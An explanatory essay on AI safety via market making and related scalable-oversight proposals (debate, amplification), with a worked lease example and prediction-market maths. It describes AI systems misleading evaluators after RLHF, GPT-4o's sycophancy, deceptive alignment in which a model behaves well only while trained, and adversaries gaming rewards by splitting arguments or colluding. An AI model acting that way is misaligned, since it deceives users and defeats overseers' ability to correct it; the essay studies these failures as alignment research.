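# Market making as a form of AI safety via debate

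## Background: training a model on answers a person cannot check

AI safety via market making is a proposed method for training an AI model to answer questions whose answers people cannot check for themselves. Evan Hubinger, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described it in *AI safety via market making* (2020). One model learns to predict what a human judge will end up believing about a question. A second model learns to produce arguments that change the prediction, and the exchange continues until no argument changes it. The name comes from prediction markets, where the price of a bet on a claim serves as an estimate of the claim's probability. Several other proposals share its purpose, and all of them respond to a difficulty in how developers now train language models.

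### Approval as a training signal

Training a model requires some measure of how well it is doing. A program can compute the score in a game of Go, but no program can score most useful work, so developers ask people to judge it. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which evaluators compare responses to the same query and mark the better one. Developers train a separate reward model to predict these choices, then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. This process measures whether evaluators prefer an answer, not whether it is true.

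*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by what a human can contribute. For some tasks, such as labeling an image, a person can show the model what to do. For others, such as a robot's backflip, a person can't demonstrate the task but can see whether the robot succeeded. In a third group, the answers may have flaws too subtle for a person to notice. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) calls the hardest tasks "beyond human scale" and gives economic policy and the security of a large computer network as examples. A model could be trained on how the economy turns out, but it would learn very slowly because the results take years to arrive. Developers therefore use quicker proxies, such as users' reported satisfaction, but a model trained hard on those reports may learn to keep up false appearances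 or manipulate people into giving high ratings.

A milder case occurred in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, made it flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them into impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) dates the release to 25 April and the start of the rollback to 28 April. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that a new reward signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, had helped to weaken the primary one. The clicks presumably measured fairly well whether users liked a reply, but not necessarily whether it was good.

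In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured the gap between how often people approve a model's answers and how often those answers are correct. They used questions about long passages, with known answers, and programming problems with full sets of tests. They had 35 readers and 10 students with programming experience judge a model's output from before and after RLHF, with three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program. After the training, readers approved 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points more of the answers, depending on the reward model, and the students approved 14.3 points more of the programs, but correctness barely changed. The evaluators also got worse at catching errors. With one of the reward models, the share of wrong reading answers that people accepted as right rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. For programs, the share of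 wrong ones accepted rose by 18.3 points. The models had learned to cherry-pick or invent supporting evidence, and to write faulty code that still passed every simple test an evaluator tried.

The programming result is partly due to the set-up. In a pilot, evaluators wrote only two or three simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available, and it learned to pass simple tests. The models were also small, and the evaluators were short on time. People can answer these questions with unlimited time, which is how Wen and colleagues had correct answers for comparison. The problem looks worse for questions beyond human scale, where extra time would not help the evaluator and there would be no answer key to reveal that evaluators were approving wrong answers.

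Models can also produce persuasive errors without any special training. *Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reports that when students judged AI answers to problems about digital logic circuits, 68% of their judgments on seven of the questions marked an incorrect answer as correct. The paper attributes this to plausible explanations. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026) is a theoretical study of an evaluator with partial knowledge who chooses between two systems. In this setting, made-up answers can cluster on safe, sycophantic ones, particularly when the correct answers are predictable and one system starts with a better reputation.

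Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight. Bowman and colleagues (2022) define it as the problem of supervising systems that may outdo their supervisors at most of the skills a task requires, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) repeats this definition. The obvious remedies are to pick better judges, train them, give them better review tools and have them deliberate in a structured way. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) predicts that these will fall short because human judgement is limited, however well it is organised. The alternative is to give the judge an easier task than judging the answer itself. Debate and amplification, both from 2018, are two ways of doing that.

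### Debate

Debate is a zero-sum game between two AIs, which can be copies of one model. Both receive the same question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides who won.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with the question of where to go on vacation. The first debater answers Alaska and the second answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, and a judge who stopped there would choose it. The first debater then points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. That puts Alaska ahead, until the second debater replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The exchange ends when one debater can say nothing more that would change the judge's mind and resigns.

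The full case for an answer is an enormous tree of points, counterpoints and replies. A debate follows one branch of it to the end, with each side choosing its strongest move at every fork. The judge can therefore choose between the two holiday destinations without surveying all the others, or even considering everything that bears on these two. Similarly, an amateur watching two professionals play Go may not understand most of the moves, but can tell from the final score who played better. After training, nobody needs to stage the debate. The model just gives its opening answer, which it has hopefully learned to make honest because a capable opponent could challenge it.

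All of this depends on the paper's claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Whether that holds for human judges on real questions is an empirical matter, and Irving and colleagues treat it that way. Two features of the design are relevant to what Hubinger later changed. First, the judge's verdict covers the whole debate, so a debater has reason to plan several statements ahead. Second, the judge chooses between the debaters' two answers, so if both are wrong, the judge can only pick the one that was better defended.

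### Amplification and HCH

Amplification trains a model without a contest. A person splits a hard question into subquestions, gives these to several copies of the current model, and assembles an answer from their replies. The model then trains to predict that answer directly, without the splitting. At the start, the copies answer at random, so the person is effectively working alone. The model learns the easy answers first. In the next round, the slightly better copies help the person answer somewhat harder questions, and the model learns those answers too.

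Suppose a person wants to know whether a mathematical conjecture is true. They cannot prove it, but they can see that it would follow from three lemmas, so they give each lemma to a helper. The helper with the first lemma cannot prove it directly either and splits it into three smaller lemmas, one of which is easy to prove. Once the other two are also proved, the helper can report that the first lemma holds. The person only has to check that the three original lemmas together imply the conjecture, so nobody has to understand the whole proof.

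The example comes from a comment on Paul Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), a short post, first published in 2016, that describes the ideal version of this arrangement. A man named Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the same machine. This definition produces an endless tree of Hughs who pass subquestions down and answers up. HCH is a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH". Christiano offered HCH as the best way he knew to pin down "a human's enlightened judgment". No one could build it. Hubinger (2020) notes in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* that a model that learns by imitating the person and their helpers would arrive at HCH only with infinite data, size and training time. But researchers can still ask whether HCH would give good answers, and so whether amplification has the right target.

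The subquestions have to get smaller. If each Hugh passes his question along unchanged, the chain never ends and nobody does any work. If two questions each depend on the other, breaking them down never leads to one a person can answer. Christiano conceded in the comments that the definition no longer specifies a single HCH for questions of this kind, and that ruling out the bad versions would take further work.

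Neither scheme has much of a practical record. Christiano and colleagues tried amplification on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, and their model learned them nearly as fast as one trained on the true answers. But a hand-written program split the problems into smaller ones, so the result doesn't show whether people can split up the questions they care about. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) still describes the evidence for debate as primarily theoretical. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) finds no documented case of a frontier laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production.

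### Two ways for training to go wrong

Even a perfect judge would not guarantee a safe model. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) separates two problems that any training scheme has to address.

Outer alignment is the question of whether the score that developers train a model on matches what they want. Hubinger suggests testing an objective by imagining a model that is really trying to achieve it, and asking whether anyone would be happy with that model. A model that tried to collect thumbs-up clicks would flatter its users, so that objective fails the test.

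Inner alignment concerns whether a trained model pursues the objective it was trained on. Training selects for behaviour that scores well, and different goals can produce the same behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues describe a program that learns to reach the doors in a series of mazes where every door happens to be red. It may have learned to go to doors or to go to red things, and no one can tell which from its behaviour during training. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, a program that had learned to go to red things would navigate skilfully to the red objects instead of the doors.

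Deceptive alignment is a special case of inner misalignment, and the one that most worries Hubinger. The 2019 paper explains it with a robot on a three-by-three grid. Developers want the robot to go to corner A, but it has learned the goal of reaching corner B as many times as possible over five runs of the task. The first two runs are training, and the developers can correct the robot after each of them. After that, they leave it alone. If the robot goes to B in the first run, they correct it, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in both training runs, they don't correct it, and it can go to B in the remaining three. A robot that plans over all five runs therefore goes to A during training and to B afterward.

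This example is constructed, and it assumes that the robot fully knows the rules. Hubinger and colleagues list what a real model would need to follow the same strategy: a goal that extends beyond the next correction, some understanding of what the training rewards, and an expectation that the corrections will eventually stop. The first condition is necessary because a model that cares only about the current step gains nothing by biding its time. Researchers call this short-sightedness myopia. Market making appealed to its author largely because it is compatible with a strict form of myopia.

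### The proposal

Hubinger posted the idea of market making on the AI Alignment Forum on 26 June 2020. The scheme starts from debate but drops the pair of opposing answers. A model called the predictor estimates what the judge will believe at the end, and a second model, the adversary, looks for the argument that will move this estimate furthest in either direction. In market terms, the estimate is a price that the predictor quotes, and the adversary profits by shifting it. The argument is added to the transcript, the predictor estimates again, and the loop repeats until the estimate settles. After training, the developers discard the adversary and keep the predictor. If the training has worked, the predictor's answer to a new question is what the judge would believe after hearing every relevant argument, a state that Hubinger calls a sort of reflective equilibrium.

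Parts of this idea had appeared earlier. Christiano's HCH post had listed a variant in which a market predicts what a person would say after consulting that same market. While working on the idea, Hubinger found that it closely resembled an older suggestion by Katja Grace for buying the truth from a liar. His post included no experiments. He thought it quite likely that developers could train both models competitively by fine-tuning existing language models, but said it was unclear how well this would work and that trying it would be highly valuable.

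## The training procedure, step by step

The simplest version of market making handles only yes-or-no questions. Suppose a tenant wants to know whether they can leave a flat after six months, and the lease runs to forty pages. The judge is an ordinary reader, not a lawyer. The question and the lease together form the opening transcript, Q₀. The loop in *AI safety via market making* then starts at round t = 0:

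1. The predictor reads the transcript Qₜ and states a probability, pₜ. This is its forecast of the probability that the judge will finally give to "yes".
2. The adversary reads the same transcript and writes an argument, xₜ.
3. The training program adds xₜ to the end of the transcript, which becomes Qₜ₊₁.
4. The round number goes up by one and the loop returns to the first step, unless the prediction has settled or the rounds have run out.
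5. The judge reads the whole transcript and gives a final probability, h.

The judge appears only once, at the end. In Hubinger's informal description, the adversary tries to make the judge think something as different as possible from what the predictor forecast. Asking a person after every argument would be slow, so the algorithm uses the predictor's next forecast in place of the judge's reaction. Five arguments then need one human judgment instead of five. The drawback is that the adversary learns to change the predictor's forecast, and it learns to change people's minds only to the extent that the predictor forecasts people well.

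### The two losses

Training adjusts a model so as to lower a number called its loss. The predictor's loss should grow as its forecast gets further from the judge's final answer. The standard loss for probability forecasts, known as log loss or cross-entropy, has this property:

predictor's loss in round t = −h log pₜ − (1 − h) log(1 − pₜ)

The logarithm is the natural one. If the judge ends up certain of "yes" (h = 1), the second term is zero, and the loss is about 0.11 for a forecast of 0.90 and 2.30 for a forecast of 0.10. If the judge's answers vary from run to run, the average loss is lowest when the forecast equals the average answer. For example, if the judge says 0.40 in half the runs and 0.60 in the other half, the best forecast is 0.50.

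The adversary's loss is the size of the change that follows its argument, with a minus sign in front so that a bigger change means a lower loss:

adversary's loss in round t = −|pₜ₊₁ − pₜ|

An argument that moves the forecast from 0.30 to 0.70 gives the adversary a loss of −0.40, and so does one that moves it from 0.70 back to 0.30. The adversary therefore has no fixed side and may argue for "yes" in one round and "no" in the next, depending on which would move the forecast more.

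Both models should minimize only their loss in the current round, a condition called per-step myopia. Hubinger considers this important because an adversary that planned ahead might reveal its information in small pieces to increase its total reward.

### A worked run

A run on the lease could go as follows, with invented numbers. The predictor starts at 0.30, since leases often bind tenants for a year. The adversary points to clause 12, which lets either party leave with two months' notice, and the forecast rises to 0.70. The adversary then points to clause 31, which suspends clause 12 during the first year unless the landlord consents in writing, and the forecast falls to 0.45. The third argument cites an email in which the landlord seems to consent, and the forecast rises to 0.50. The fourth, about whether an email counts as writing, and the fifth, which only rewords the fourth, leave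 it at 0.50. The judge reads all five arguments and answers 0.50.

| Round | Prediction | Predictor's loss | Next prediction | Adversary's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.780 | 0.70 | −0.40 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.780 | 0.45 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.698 | 0.50 | −0.05 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.50 (the judge's answer) | 0 |

The predictor's loss never reaches zero because the judge ended up undecided. When h is 0.50, the lowest possible loss is 0.693, so only the excess over that figure reflects error. The excess is 0.087 in each of the first two rounds, 0.005 in the third, and zero after that.

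The clause 12 argument gave the adversary a larger reward than any other argument, but it left the predictor's forecast no closer to the judge's. Forecasts of 0.30 and 0.70 are equally far from 0.50, so they give the predictor the same loss. The adversary's loss depends on how far the forecast moves, and accuracy affects only the predictor's loss.

The predictor's loss gives it no reason to defeat the adversary by refusing to move, unless its forecast is already right. A predictor that stayed at 0.30 for all five rounds would have a total loss of 3.90, compared with 3.65 for the run above and 3.47 for one that stayed at 0.50.

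After the run, training corrects every forecast towards the judge's answer, including those made before the predictor had seen the relevant arguments. Models of this kind usually compute probabilities on the log-odds scale, where each correction is proportional to h − pₜ, which is 0.20 in round 0, −0.20 in round 1 and 0.05 in round 2. The predictor learns very little from one lease, but over thousands it can learn that a generous exit clause often comes with an exception further on. On the next such lease it should start nearer to 0.50, and the adversary will gain less by quoting clause 12.

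### Why the prediction should stop moving

The predictor forecasts the judge's final belief rather than their current one. If it can predict that the adversary will cite clause 31 and that the judge will accept the point, its forecast should account for clause 31 before anyone mentions it. In the same way, a person who already knows the convincing argument they will hear tomorrow has no reason to wait until then to change their mind.

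Probability theory makes this exact. At the lowest possible loss, each forecast is the average of the judge's final answers, given the transcript so far:

pₜ = E[h | Qₜ]

The law of iterated expectations then gives the average of the next forecast:

E[pₜ₊₁ | Qₜ] = pₜ

Today's best forecast equals the average of tomorrow's best forecasts. If the predictor can forecast that its estimate will rise, the estimate is already too low.

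The law rules out predictable drift in the forecast but still allows it to move. Suppose the forecast is 0.50 and the adversary is equally likely to produce an argument that raises it to 0.80 or one that lowers it to 0.20. The next forecast still averages 0.50, so the predictor has made no mistake, but the adversary gains 0.30 either way. The forecast stays fixed only if the predictor can tell which argument is coming, or if all the possible arguments would leave the judge with the same belief. The main objection to the claim that training will settle is that an adversary might gain by remaining unpredictable.

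An argument can also move the forecast without adding any fact, by supplying reasoning the predictor hadn't done. The law describes an ideal reasoner who has already drawn every conclusion from what they know. The clauses were in the lease from the start, so an ideal reader would have allowed for them in round 0. A real model may miss the connection between clauses 12 and 31 until the adversary points it out.

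The Alignment Research Center's *Research update: Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* is about reasoners of this limited kind. A heuristic estimator is a fast program that takes in arguments about a quantity and returns a best guess at its value. One example of such a quantity is the number of twin primes in a given range. The number has an exact value, but a program with limited time may have to estimate it, and a good argument can improve the estimate. Market making similarly needs a trained predictor to do enough of the adversary's thinking in advance that hearing the argument doesn't change its prediction.

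### When to stop

Hubinger doesn't commit to one stopping rule. The loop can end when the prediction converges, after a chosen number of rounds, or on some combination of the two. The survey *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) describes only the version with a fixed number of rounds, in which the exchange repeats T times before the judge sees the arguments.

The stopping rule affects what the judge reads. With a fixed number of rounds, the adversary can't answer the last argument. If clause 12 came up in the final round, the judge would read about the right to leave but not the exception. Under a convergence rule, an argument that changes the forecast a lot leads to another round, in which the adversary can look for the reply.

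Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, combine the two in one rule. They prompted existing language models to play both parts and stopped after ten predictions, or sooner if the last three lay within 0.2 of one another. In the lease example, the last three predictions span 0.40 after the third prediction, 0.25 after the fourth and 0.05 after the fifth, so their rule would stop the loop after the fifth, as in the worked run.

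The same rule would stop a run that went 0.40, 0.50, 0.60, even though the forecast is still climbing by 0.10 a round and has just crossed from "probably no" to "probably yes". A tighter threshold would let this run continue but would need more rounds, and the judge has to read everything the adversary writes. Gho and colleagues count a convergence test as an advantage over debate, where they see the end point as depending on subjective judgment or an arbitrary limit on rounds. The advantage seems smaller to me, since someone also had to choose the values 0.2 and ten.

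Predictions may also stop moving because the adversary is bad at finding good arguments. A prediction is fully settled when no further argument from the adversary would move it, and three similar numbers in a row are only a sign of that.

In *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026) generalise market making to a mechanism in which many copies of one model take turns adding information, and each piece has a cost. The process ends when the next copy estimates that it would earn less by adding anything than by staying silent. They advise against capping the number of turns because the payments are not zero-sum, so a known, fixed set of copies could collude to raise their total reward. In an open-ended process, another copy could join and disrupt the collusion.

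Their rule can also stop in the wrong place. In their example, a person prefers the first of two options, although the second is better by one unit of value. One piece of information, with a small penalty for presenting it, favours the second option. Another, also with a small penalty, refutes the first piece. A third would answer the refutation, but it carries a penalty of 100, so no copy will present it for a gain of one. Since the refutation would go unanswered, no copy offers the first piece either, and the person keeps the worse option. The rule can therefore stop while there are still arguments that would change the person's mind. Market making as Hubinger describes it puts no penalty on arguments, but any real adversary has limited length and computing time, which could have a similar effect.

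### The last round

The adversary's loss compares each forecast with the next one, but no forecast follows the final argument. Hubinger gives two ways to supply the missing value, depending on how developers train the adversary.

If they use reinforcement learning, they can put the judge's answer in the empty place. The adversary tries an argument and receives a score, and training makes high-scoring arguments more likely, regardless of where the score came from. In the lease run, the judge's answer of 0.50 matches the last forecast, so the fifth argument scores 0. If the judge had said 0.60, it would have scored 0.10.

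The other way of training works backwards through the predictor to calculate how a small change in the adversary's output would have changed the next forecast. Developers can't run that calculation through a person, so they would run the predictor once more, on the transcript with the final argument included, and use that forecast.

The case in which the judge answers 0.60 also shows why the procedure needs a judge. The loop ended based only on the predictor's forecasts, which had settled at 0.50, but a predictor can be steady and still be wrong about people. Only the judge's final answer can expose this error, and training would then pull all five forecasts towards 0.60. In that run, the last two forecasts would have losses above the minimum even though the adversary could no longer move them.

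### Letting the adversary consult the predictor

In the first published version of the algorithm, the adversary received the transcript and the current forecast, pₜ. Hubinger later edited the second step to give the adversary access to the predictor itself, on any question, not just the one under discussion.

An adversary with access to the predictor can draft twenty arguments, add each one to a separate copy of the transcript, and see how the forecast changes. With only the current forecast, it would have to guess which argument would change the forecast most. Testing the arguments takes computing time but no human time. But it also lets the adversary search directly for whatever changes the forecast, including arguments that exploit the predictor's errors about the judge. The judge's final answer corrects such errors only on the transcripts that a judge reads.

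The adversary can also cite the predictor's answers to smaller questions instead of proving a difficult step to the judge. The judge then checks only the step that connects those answers. In theory, this greatly extends the problems that a judge with limited time can settle. Hubinger's *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020) uses this version.

### What the developers keep

At deployment, the predictor answers a user's question from the question alone, without an adversary or a judge. This answer is p₀ in the algorithm's notation.

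The first forecast therefore matters more than the others. If training had stopped after the lease run, the tenant would have received the answer 0.30, one of the worst forecasts of the run, without the benefit of the later arguments. The later rounds are useful in training because they show the judge the considerations that the first forecast should have accounted for. If training succeeded, the model's first forecast would be 0.50.

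The adversary's target is less stable because it changes whenever the predictor learns. An argument that worked earlier stops working once the predictor has learned to anticipate it. Hubinger calls the adversary's objective highly unstable and thinks the adversary is unlikely to be very useful in the limit. If the predictor came to anticipate every argument, none would earn any reward, so training would no longer favour one argument over another and the adversary might output anything.

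The adversary still has a purpose during training. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* points out that the adversary gets no reward at equilibrium, but its presence leaves the predictor with only one best strategy. Without an adversary, the judge would answer on first impressions and the predictor would learn to forecast those. If the judge's first impression of the lease was that tenants can never leave early, a forecast near zero would have a low loss. With an adversary ready to quote clause 12, the same forecast would have a high loss.

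Training can't guarantee much about questions unlike those it included, and some questions may need more rounds of argument than any in training. A predictor trained on exchanges of five or ten rounds might learn to predict the judge's eventual conclusion, or it might learn to predict what the judge would think after ten rounds. Both produce the same losses on the training questions, so we can't tell from the losses which one the model has learned.

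Even a predictor that generalises well would be of limited use in this form, because it returns a number without an explanation and Hubinger expects it to get at least some answers wrong. The tenant would learn that the chances are about even, but not that the outcome depends on an email.

### Open-ended questions

When a question isn't yes-or-no, the predictor assigns a probability to every text the judge could write as a final answer. Language models can already do this because they generate text one small piece at a time, with a probability for each piece. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole answer. Gho and colleagues, whose tests all reduce to yes-or-no tasks, also suggest extending the method with a distribution over answers.

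The loop stays the same, except that the judge finishes by writing an answer, a, instead of stating a probability. Let Pₜ(a) be the probability that the predictor gave to that answer in round t. The log loss becomes:

predictor's loss in round t = −log Pₜ(a)

The adversary can no longer measure its success by subtracting one number from another. Hubinger's replacement measures how well the predictor's old distribution would have done as a forecast of its new one. In cross-entropy form, with the sum running over all possible answers y, it is:

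adversary's loss in round t = Σ Pₜ₊₁(y) log Pₜ(y)

The sum is negative, and it gets lower when the new distribution gives high probability to answers that had low probability in the old one. Developers can estimate the sum by sampling answers from the new distribution and looking up their probabilities in the old one, since there are too many possible texts to add up a term for each.

Suppose the tenant asks how soon they can leave. The predictor gives 0.70 to "after six months", 0.20 to "after a year" and 0.10 to "not before the lease ends". The adversary cites clause 31, and the probabilities change to 0.08, 0.90 and 0.02. The judge eventually writes "after a year". The predictor's loss is 1.61 for the first forecast and 0.11 for the second, and the adversary's loss for the argument is −1.52.

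This measure behaves differently from the one for yes-or-no questions. An argument that changed nothing would still have a loss of −0.80, because the measure includes the uncertainty of the new distribution. An argument that made the predictor certain of "after six months", which it already thought likely, would have a loss of only −0.36. The adversary would therefore do better to leave the forecast unchanged than to confirm the leading answer, whereas in the yes-or-no version a move from 0.70 to 1 gives a reward of 0.30. Developers could avoid this by subtracting the uncertainty of the new distribution from the reward. The result is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure that is zero when the distribution stays the same and positive otherwise.

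The same answer can also be worded in different ways. "After a year" and "Twelve months from the start date" may mean the same thing to the tenant, but they are different texts with different probabilities. An adversary could earn a reward by getting the judge to reword the same conclusion, and a convergence test might keep running while the predictor's probabilities shifted between two phrasings. A practical version would probably have to group equivalent answers before comparing distributions, which requires a reliable way to identify them.

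Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh extend the scheme from answers to decisions. After each new piece of information, their mechanism records what the person would now choose. When the exchange ends, the person uses everything they have learned to estimate how much each piece improved the choice, minus its cost. The copy of the model that supplied the piece receives that estimate as its reward. Forecasting the answer to a yes-or-no question is a special case in which the person chooses what probability to state. They show that at equilibrium the first copy supplies a piece of information that no later copy can profitably add to, and all the later copies stay silent. For the tenant, that would mean one message covering the exit clause, its exception and the landlord's email.

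## How the adversary is paid

The adversary is paid according to how far its argument moves the forecast, even if the forecast ends up no closer to the judge's answer. Hubinger took this payment rule from prediction markets, where a person who can influence an event can make money by betting on it first.

### A trader who can change the odds

In a prediction market on a yes-or-no event, a "yes" share pays $1 if the event happens and a "no" share pays $1 if it doesn't. When "yes" costs 30 cents, "no" costs 70. *CS269I*, Tim Roughgarden's lecture notes on incentives in computer science, explains why the price carries information. A trader who puts the probability at 0.40 expects to collect 40 cents on a "yes" share and will buy one for anything less. Someone who puts it at 0.20 will buy "no" for anything under 80 cents. We can read the price as the traders' joint estimate of the probability.

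Most traders can't affect the event. Suppose one of them can, through an action that changes the probability from p to q, and that this trader's stake is too small to move the price. One dollar buys 1/p "yes" shares, each worth q on average after the action, or 1/(1 − p) "no" shares, each worth 1 − q. The expected profit per dollar is therefore:

on "yes": q/p − 1 = (q − p)/p

on "no": (1 − q)/(1 − p) − 1 = (p − q)/(1 − p)

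The trader should buy "yes" before raising the probability and "no" before lowering it. In both cases, the profit grows with the distance between p and q. *Prediction Markets are for Outcomes Beyond Our Control*, a forum discussion, gives an extreme example in which a contract costs $1 and pays $100 if somebody writes a certain post. That person can buy the contract, write the post and make a $99 profit.

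The two formulas have different slopes, so the largest change in probability isn't always the most profitable. At a price of 0.30, raising the probability to 0.50 earns 67 cents on the dollar, while lowering it to zero earns only 43 cents, even though the change is 50% larger. This is because shares in the unlikely outcome are cheaper, so a dollar buys more of them. Market making doesn't have this bias because its reward, |pₜ₊₁ − pₜ|, matches the expected profit of a trader who may buy only one share, which is q − p for "yes" and p − q for "no". Under either reward, the trader has nothing left to gain once no available action would change the probability.

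A trader who can influence the event is a problem in an ordinary market, but *AI safety via market making* makes use of such traders. If traders can influence the event and the price still holds steady, the price must already account for anything they could profitably do. In the post example, other traders would realise that its author stands to gain, buy the contract and drive up the price. A stable price is then roughly the probability after every possible manipulation, including those that nobody has carried out yet.

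Hubinger turns this into a training procedure in which the event is the judge ending up believing a claim, and the actions are arguments. The predictor is the market maker and the adversary is the trader. A prediction that no argument would shift is an estimate of the judge's reflective equilibrium.

Hubinger says the analogy is imperfect because training runs for a limited number of rounds. He thinks that training until the prediction converges should mostly fix this, since the adversary would already have used any single argument that could change the prediction much.

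The adversary also differs from a trader in that it earns the same for a move in either direction, whereas a trader who buys "yes" and then makes an argument that backfires loses money. A trader can also hold a share until the market settles, but the adversary in effect sells at the next price. In the lease example, the adversary buys "yes" at 0.30, cites clause 12 and sells at 0.70, for a profit of 0.40. If it had to wait for the judge's answer of 0.50, it would make 0.20. When the predictor's forecasts are as good as they can be, selling early and holding earn the same on average. Early in training the forecasts are worse, and the adversary can profit from an argument whose effect won't last.

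### Grace's scheme for hiring a liar

Katja Grace had already proposed paying people for changes of mind. In her post *How to buy a truth from a liar*, a buyer wants the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether to follow a certain plan, and knows an expert but doesn't trust them. The buyer can check that each piece of evidence is real but can't tell what the expert has left out, and an expert with plenty of evidence can probably make a case for either answer. The buyer can't offer a bonus for the truth because they don't know which answer is true.

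Grace's solution is to pay the expert every time the buyer changes their mind within a set period. Suppose the period is about to end and the buyer believes "no", although the full evidence supports "yes". The expert can reveal the evidence they have held back and collect one more payment. An expert who wants as much money as possible will therefore never leave the buyer with the wrong answer, though they may keep back evidence that wouldn't have changed the buyer's answer. Grace thinks the buyer only needs some chance of changing their mind on seeing all the evidence, so they don't have to be a perfect reasoner.

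The buyer also has a reason to cheat, since they could change their mind after hearing the evidence and deny it to save the fee. Grace suggests tying the stated belief to a bet, or to an action the buyer commits to take when the period ends, so that a buyer who pretends to believe "no" has to act on it. Market making avoids this problem because the predictor pays nothing when its forecast moves, and its training loss favours accurate forecasts.

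Grace also expects the scheme to work for questions about what someone ought to do, even if the expert doesn't understand or share the buyer's values. The expert only has to know what would change the buyer's mind. This is attractive for AI safety because developers could use an adversary without first giving it good values. But the argument holds only if the buyer can check the evidence and take in everything the expert withheld before time runs out. A judge reading a model's arguments about a hard question may not be able to do either.

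### What splitting pays

Paul Christiano also considered Grace's scheme and, by Hubinger's account, eventually decided it was untenable. An expert who plans ahead can collect more money by breaking the information into ever smaller pieces. The following arithmetic, which comes from neither Grace nor Christiano, illustrates how much more.

Suppose a judge's belief is 0.50 and the full information would move it to 0 or 1 with equal probability. If the expert earns the distance the belief moves, as in market making, the expert earns 0.50 by revealing everything at once.

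The expert could give hints instead. If a hint comes out favourable 55% of the time when the true answer is "yes" and 45% of the time when it is "no", it moves the belief from 0.5 to 0.55 or 0.45. Further hints of suitable strength keep the belief moving by 0.05 at a time. If the judge weighs each hint correctly, the next move is as likely to be up as down, by the law of iterated expectations. The belief therefore follows a random walk until it reaches 0 or 1. The average number of steps is the distance to one end multiplied by the distance to the other, both counted in steps, which gives 10 × 10 = 100. At 0.05 a step, the expert earns 5 on average, ten times the payment for telling the judge the answer.

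| Size of each step | Average number of steps | Total payment by distance | Total payment by squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.10 | 25 | 2.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.05 | 100 | 5.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 2,500 | 25.00 | 0.25 |

The extra money comes from moves that cancel out. Ten steps straight from 0.50 to 1 would earn only 0.50 in total, but in the 100-step walk, an average of 55 steps go towards the eventual answer and 45 go away from it.

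Grace pays for each change of side, regardless of how far the belief moves, but her rule has the same weakness. With steps of 0.05, the belief returns to 0.50 nine times on average and is equally likely to leave on either side each time, so the buyer switches sides about 4.5 times. With steps of 0.01, the buyer switches 24.5 times.

In all these cases the judge reaches the right answer, so a patient buyer with a large budget loses only time and money. A training run with a fixed number of rounds may end before the judge reaches that answer. After ten hints that each move the belief by 0.05, the belief is typically only about 0.16 from where it started.

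Paying by the squared distance would remove the gain from splitting, as the last column of the table shows, but only if the judge weighs evidence correctly. The square of the total change equals the sum of the squared steps plus twice the product of every pair of steps. With such a judge, earlier steps don't help to predict later ones, so the products average zero. The judge always ends 0.50 from the starting point, so the squared steps must add up to 0.25 on average, however many there are. If an expert can persuade a less careful judge to go up to 0.90 and back down to 0.50 before revealing the answer, the payments are 0.16, 0.16 and 0.25, which add up to 0.57.

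Another way to remove the gain is to pay only on the final verdict, so that a bettor earns nothing by moving the judge's opinion back and forth beforehand. In *Of arguments and wagers*, a post that Christiano (2020) dates to 2014, Alice and Bob bet on what a judge, Judy, will conclude. If each would give 2-to-1 odds on winning the argument, Judy can take both bets and profit whoever wins, which pays for the time she spends listening. If they agree on the odds, she can adopt them as her own estimate without hearing the argument.

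### Caring only about the present step

Hubinger keeps the distance-based reward and relies on per-step myopia to stop the adversary from splitting its information across rounds. Per-step myopia means that the adversary cares only about the current round. The weaker per-episode myopia would not prevent splitting, because the adversary would care about all the rewards in the current training episode, though only those, and an episode here covers every round of argument on one question.

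If the judge again starts at 0.50, the adversary could first give partial information that moves the belief to 0.80 or 0.20, which earns it 0.30, and reveal the rest in the next round. From 0.80, the belief has an 80% chance of rising by 0.20 and a 20% chance of falling by 0.80, so the adversary earns another 0.32 on average. The total of 0.62 beats the 0.50 it would earn by revealing everything at once. An adversary with per-step myopia compares only the first-round rewards, 0.30 and 0.50, so it reveals everything at once. Partial myopia may not prevent splitting, because this split becomes worthwhile once the adversary gives the next reward more than 62.5% of the present reward's weight, and other splits become worthwhile at lower weights.

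The condition seems impossible for a human expert to meet, since any expert for hire would care about the next payment. *AI safety via market making* considers it more of an advantage than a drawback for a model. Hubinger points out that nearly every training scheme needs some form of myopia. Without it, a model in amplification that imitates a person it also advises might learn to give advice that makes the person easier to predict. Reinforcement learning probably needs per-episode myopia to avoid deceptive alignment. He also suspects that per-step myopia is easier to enforce, because developers would only have to detect whether a model plans ahead, not how far.

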